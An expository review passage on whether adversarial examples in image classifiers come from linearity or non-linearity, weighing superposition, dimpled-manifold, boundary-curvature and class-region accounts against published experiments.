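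Some models share more weaknesses than others. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks in 306 pairings. Examples made with VGG networks fooled many others, but those made with several newer designs mainly fooled networks in the same family. Li and colleagues found that how a network was trained mattered more than its design. Adversarial examples transferred well between three designs trained on labelled images, but poorly between two ResNet-50 networks when one was trained with contrastive learning.

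Robust networks are often the best source of transferable examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that targeted attacks transfer far better when they are made with slightly robust networks, and suggests that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) finds that too much robustness reduces the benefit. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that adversarially trained networks make better sources, and attributes this to their focus on the meaningful parts of an image. These results complicate Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that transfer comes from non-robust features. They don't clearly support linearity either, because adversarial training changes a network's features as well as making the network more linear around real images.

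The most recent evidence comes from programs that detect AI-generated or manipulated faces. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes that transfer depends mainly on the relationship between the two detectors, not on the attack or the target alone. Detectors that started from the same pretrained network were especially likely to share adversarial examples. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study didn't measure gradients or internal features, so it doesn't show whether related detectors respond to an attack in the same nearly linear way or merely rely on the same patterns.

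## Do later explanations favour linearity or non-linearity?

Shared fragile patterns explain why one adversarial example fools many models, but not why such faint patterns influence a network's answer so much. Three later accounts address this: that networks pack too many features into too few dimensions, that their decision boundaries lie close to the data and almost parallel to it, and that they confidently assign far too many images to every class. We can ask whether each account needs a non-linear function and whether it covers softmax regression, though none was meant to settle the dispute over linearity.

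### Features that share directions

A layer of a network turns an image into a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. Only n directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than n features has to let some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It usually works because most features are absent from most images, but it causes interference. When one feature is active, the network also slightly detects every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

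Suppose a classifier receives three numbers, a, b and c, which measure the evidence for classes A, B and C. The right answer is the class with the most evidence. The classifier has only two internal dimensions, and it gives A the direction (1, 0), B the direction (0, 1) and C the direction (0.8, 0.6). It adds up these directions in proportion to the evidence, then measures how far the total extends in each class's direction:

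- logit of A = a + 0.8c
- logit of B = b + 0.6c
- logit of C = c + 0.8a + 0.6b

| Evidence for A, B, C | Logits of A, B, C | Answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0.8 | A | A |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0.4, 1.04 | C | A |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.4, 1 | C | A |

In the second row, adding evidence for B makes the classifier output C, which has no evidence. In the third row, the attacker changes every number by 0.25, although 0.2 would be enough to reach the boundary. With three internal dimensions, the logits could equal the evidence. The attacker would then need a change of 0.5, which would make A no longer the right answer.

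Superposition does this damage only if the overlaps are uneven. If the three directions were 120° apart, each logit would be 1.5 times the evidence for its class minus half the total evidence, so the classifier would always be right even though three features shared two dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis describe how interference can add up across many features. A network can suppress a little interference by giving a unit a negative bias, so that its ReLU outputs zero. But if 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5, while changes with random signs typically shift it by only 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument about many small changes to pixels.

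To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis used a toy network, of a kind introduced by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. The network packs more features into the same space when the features are rarer, so they varied the amount of superposition by training 30 versions with features present between 10% and 100% of the time. Versions with more superposition were more vulnerable to a one-step attack whose perturbation was a tenth as long as the average input, except for a dip in vulnerability when features shared dimensions in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

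Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. These results are good evidence of cause and effect in the toy network, although "vulnerable" there means having a large reconstruction error rather than predicting the wrong class.

The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody knows how to adjust its superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, and Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. But activations that varied in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlapped.

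They also counted the autoencoder features active in the network's last stage. Normal images activated 126 on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The idea that adversarial examples work by activating many interfering features therefore fits PGD, a multi-step attack, much better than FGSM, a one-step attack.

### An interference model that is also linear

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy classifier much like the three-feature example. Its input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. One matrix, W, compresses the input to m numbers, where m is less than k, and a second matrix turns these into logits. There is no activation function between them, so every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. The model is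 therefore softmax regression, except that the weight vectors for the k classes can't all be linearly independent.

The best attack therefore has a simple formula. To move an input from class j to class k under a 2-norm limit, the attacker changes it in proportion to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where w_k and w_j are the rows of the second matrix for the two classes. This is just the difference between the two classes' weights on the original inputs. In the three-feature example, the best direction from A to C is (−0.2, 0.6, 0.2). It raises the evidence for B three times as much as the evidence for C.

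Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the changes that PGD found.

| Classes | Internal dimensions | Similarity of PGD to the formula | Similarity of random directions to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

They concluded that PGD systematically exploits superposition, but any good gradient attack on a linear classifier should find roughly this direction with or without it. The agreement confirms that the formula is right and that PGD works, but it provides little evidence about what made the weights vulnerable.

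Removing the bottleneck is a better test. When the model had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size tested, because every perturbation that changed the model's answer also changed the correct one. Both versions were linear, so the compression must have caused the adversarial examples in the other version. However, the true rule in this task is a comparison of sums, which a linear model can represent exactly, and no such rule is known for photographs.

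The toy model also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two models whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. The researchers tested seven classes in two dimensions and varied which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, different training runs arranged the features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the correlations fixed the order of the features around a circle, 98% transferred.

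They then turned to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that processes a picture as a set of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the final one and recorded how each successful attack pushed the logits of all the classes. They compared this pattern with the one predicted from overlaps between the final layer's weights, leaving out the original class and the class the attack produced. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

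| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

When the layer has only two numbers, all ten logits depend on them, so an attack can hardly raise one logit without moving the others predictably. At a width of 10, the prediction was poor, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore seems to explain little about the most accurate of these networks. Interference between features in earlier layers could still matter, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

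Networks without a narrow layer can also compress their activations into fewer dimensions. As weight decay rose, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. However, the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how large the attack has to be.

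The superposition account doesn't cover ordinary softmax regression. By the researchers' definition, superposition requires more features than dimensions, and the features must still be approximately recoverable. A softmax classifier for MNIST has only ten classes and 784 inputs, so its classes don't have to share directions. Logistic regression compresses 784 pixels into one score, but nobody could recover the pixels from that score. Yet FGSM fools both models about 99% of the time. The researchers accept that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They present their work as a refinement of the linearity hypothesis, in which linearity lets gradient attacks work and the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

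### Boundaries that hug the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) starts from the widely held view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. The paper compares this manifold to a flat sheet floating in a cube, with images of cats on some parts of the sheet and images of guacamole on others.

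They argue that training produces a boundary between the classes that lies almost against the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The boundary needs only shallow dimples to get on the right side of each image. We might expect it to cut straight through the sheet, far from most images.

A simple formula shows how this works. Let z be the height above the sheet, and let s be a function of position on the sheet that equals 1 at the cats and −1 at the guacamole. The classifier answers "cat" whenever

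s + 100z

is positive. On the sheet, z is zero and every answer is right. But lowering a cat by just over 0.01 changes its classification, however far away the nearest guacamole is.

The steep slope makes training easier. With a slope of 100, the boundary only has to rise by 0.02 between a cat and a bowl of guacamole, rather than the 2 it would need with a slope of 1. Shamir and colleagues think networks can have such steep slopes because they add up a huge number of inputs. This explanation is close to Goodfellow and colleagues'.

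The formula combines elements of both explanations. The boundary is curved because s has to follow the positions of the cats and the guacamole, but the score is exactly linear in z, the direction of the attack.

In experiments with artificial data on a line or a flat sheet, the boundary of a network with 4,000 hidden units first moved towards the data and then formed dimples, as the model predicts. The boundary of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 cannot be seen directly, but its average distance from test images fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, although other accounts of training could also predict an early drop.

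### Are adversarial changes perpendicular to the data?

The model's most distinctive prediction is that adversarial changes are almost at right angles to the surface. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface around each image with an autoencoder. They gave it 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, and used only two classes each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They then split each PGD change into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it.

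Let R be the length of the whole change divided by the length of the part along the surface. A large R means the change is nearly perpendicular to the surface. But when the surface has k dimensions and the space around it has n, even a random change has an R of about √(n/k).

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| R for adversarial changes | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| R for random changes | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

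CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where adversarial changes were closer to perpendicular than random ones. On MNIST, adversarial changes leaned towards the surface, and the researchers suggest this may be because a linear classifier can separate the digits. Most directions are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface, so these results don't show that training makes perpendicular directions more likely.

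The researchers also measured how much of the change in the logits came from the part along the surface, and how much further PGD had to go if it could move only along the surface or only at right angles to it. A straight-line model makes a prediction for each of these. If the score is linear and the attack follows its gradient:

1. The part along the surface has 1/R of the total length and captures 1/R of the slope, so it produces 1/R² of the effect.
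2. An attacker restricted to the surface can use only 1/R of the slope, and so must go R times as far.
3. An attacker restricted to perpendicular directions loses very little slope, and must go 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as far.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the part along the surface: measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Linear prediction | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Distance along the surface: measured | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
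| Linear prediction | 3.7 times | 5.6 times | 5.5 times |
| Distance at right angles: measured | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| Linear prediction | 1.04 times | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |

The match is close, so a nearly linear score explains these results without dimples. Shamir and colleagues themselves describe the classifier as almost linear within a small distance of an image. Their model is non-linear mainly because the boundary bends from one image to another.

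When PGD turned an 8 into a 2, the small part of the adversarial change along the surface darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8, while the larger perpendicular part was hard to interpret. This helps explain why adversarial changes usually look like noise.

The model offers another explanation for the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all looked mislabelled. Suppose an attack pushes cats below the old boundary and birds above it, and the birds are now labelled "cat". A new network has to put its boundary between the two groups, roughly where the old one was. Real cats still lie above it, so the new network classifies them correctly.

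Salvatore and colleagues object to theories that attribute adversarial examples to inputs outside the image surface. They cite Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples on the surface too. This counts against any claim that adversarial examples must lie outside the surface, but the dimpled model predicts only that the closest ones do. Shamir and colleagues don't explain transfer, though they hope the common shape of the image surface will account for it.

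Softmax regression can't have dimples, because its boundaries are flat. It can still have steep slopes out of the surface, as a dimpled network does, if its boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary.

### How much do real boundaries bend?

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of boundaries in CIFAR-10 networks. The principal curvatures at a point on a surface describe how sharply it bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, which are all zero if the boundary is flat. Calculating them requires second derivatives, so they replaced ReLUs with a smoother activation function. They examined ten adversarial directions for each of 50 images.

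At every point measured, the boundaries curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. They curved more between an image and its adversarial version than between two test images, and more in adversarial directions than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened them, especially near the images. Training method affected curvature much more than network design did.

The number of adversarial directions is also evidence against complete linearity. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, each at right angles to the rest. In a softmax classifier with ten classes, their search should stop after at most nine. There are only nine gaps between the correct logit and the others, so once the search has used up their gradients, a move at right angles to all of them leaves every gap unchanged. (Pixel limits and an imperfect search could produce a few more, though usually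 at much greater distances.)

The later directions were not much longer. The table shows accuracy when the attacker uses only the first direction or only the tenth:

| ResNet-50 | No attack | First direction, length 0.25 | Tenth direction, length 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 95.3% | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 90.8% | 79.9% | 90.8% |

The normally trained network's gradient must therefore change direction substantially within a short distance of the image, so the network can't be treated as a single linear classifier throughout that neighbourhood. It could still be nearly linear along the first adversarial direction, which is enough for a one-step attack.

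In the same paper, Paiton and colleagues find a flaw in an earlier count of adversarial directions by Tramèr and colleagues. The earlier method constructed perpendicular directions and then clipped pixels to the allowed range, which changed the angles between the directions. In a check of 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular, so the counts of 44 and 15 directions are unreliable.

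### Class regions that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the size of the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class.

Their main measure of its size is the participation ratio. They collect many images from the region, find the variance λ in each independent direction, and calculate

(sum of the λs)² / (sum of the squared λs).

The figures of about 3,060 directions for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real images are participation ratios. This ratio is 3 if the images vary equally in three directions, but only 1.04 if the variances in those directions are 1, 0.01 and 0.01. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images.

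The pattern also held for larger pictures, with an ImageNet network's regions spanning more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. In CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, the region for a meaningless string of letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks generally had lower-dimensional regions, down to an average of about 250 dimensions. In a network that kept 71% accuracy under attack, the regions for horses, dogs and deer had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and some of the samples were recognisable animals. But in a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the regions still had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class, and the samples looked like noise. A network can therefore become much more robust while its regions remain high-dimensional.

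Salvatore and colleagues calculated how far a random point lies from a randomly placed ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The distance was about 22 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 7 for one with all 3,072. Higher-dimensional regions therefore tend to be closer, but 7 is still far too large to explain adversarial examples. A max-norm limit of 8/255 allows a change of length 1.7 at most, and Paiton and colleagues measured the nearest boundary as typically only about 0.1 away. High dimension would have to combine with something else to bring the regions that close.

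### Would a linear classifier look any different?

The confident regions of a linear classifier are full-dimensional too. Logistic regression assigns a class more than 90% probability wherever its score exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. That condition restricts the image in only one direction.

The sampling method would give such a classifier almost the same result as the deep network. Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient, which in logistic regression always points along the weights. The search therefore changes the noise in only one direction and leaves it intact in the other 3,071, so the participation ratio would be about 3,071 if we ignore pixel limits. If the search started from plain images of random colours instead, the samples could vary in at most four directions, three for colour and one for the weights. This means the measured dimension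 depends partly on where the search begins.

The comparison with real photographs is also uneven, because the figure of about 10 dimensions describes the photographs in a collection, not every image that people would recognise as a cat. People would still recognise a cat with a little noise added to every pixel, so the region they call "cat" is full-dimensional as well.

Oversized regions don't always produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin's black and white images vary in only about 5,000 of 10,000 directions. The linear classifier's regions extend in all 10,000, but it has no adversarial examples.

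This account describes how much space a class takes up. Both linear and non-linear functions can give a class too much space, so the account doesn't conflict with the linearity hypothesis the way the explanation based on pockets of wrong answers did.

A change in steepness could explain the trend across the 18 networks. If adversarial training makes a network's slopes gentler, fooling it takes a larger change to the input. The search also has to alter random noise much more before the network becomes confident, which erases more of the original noise and lowers the measured dimension. The search moved furthest for the networks with the lowest-dimensional regions, which fits this explanation. Nobody trained any of these networks specifically to shrink its regions, so the comparison can't show whether doing that would make a network robust.
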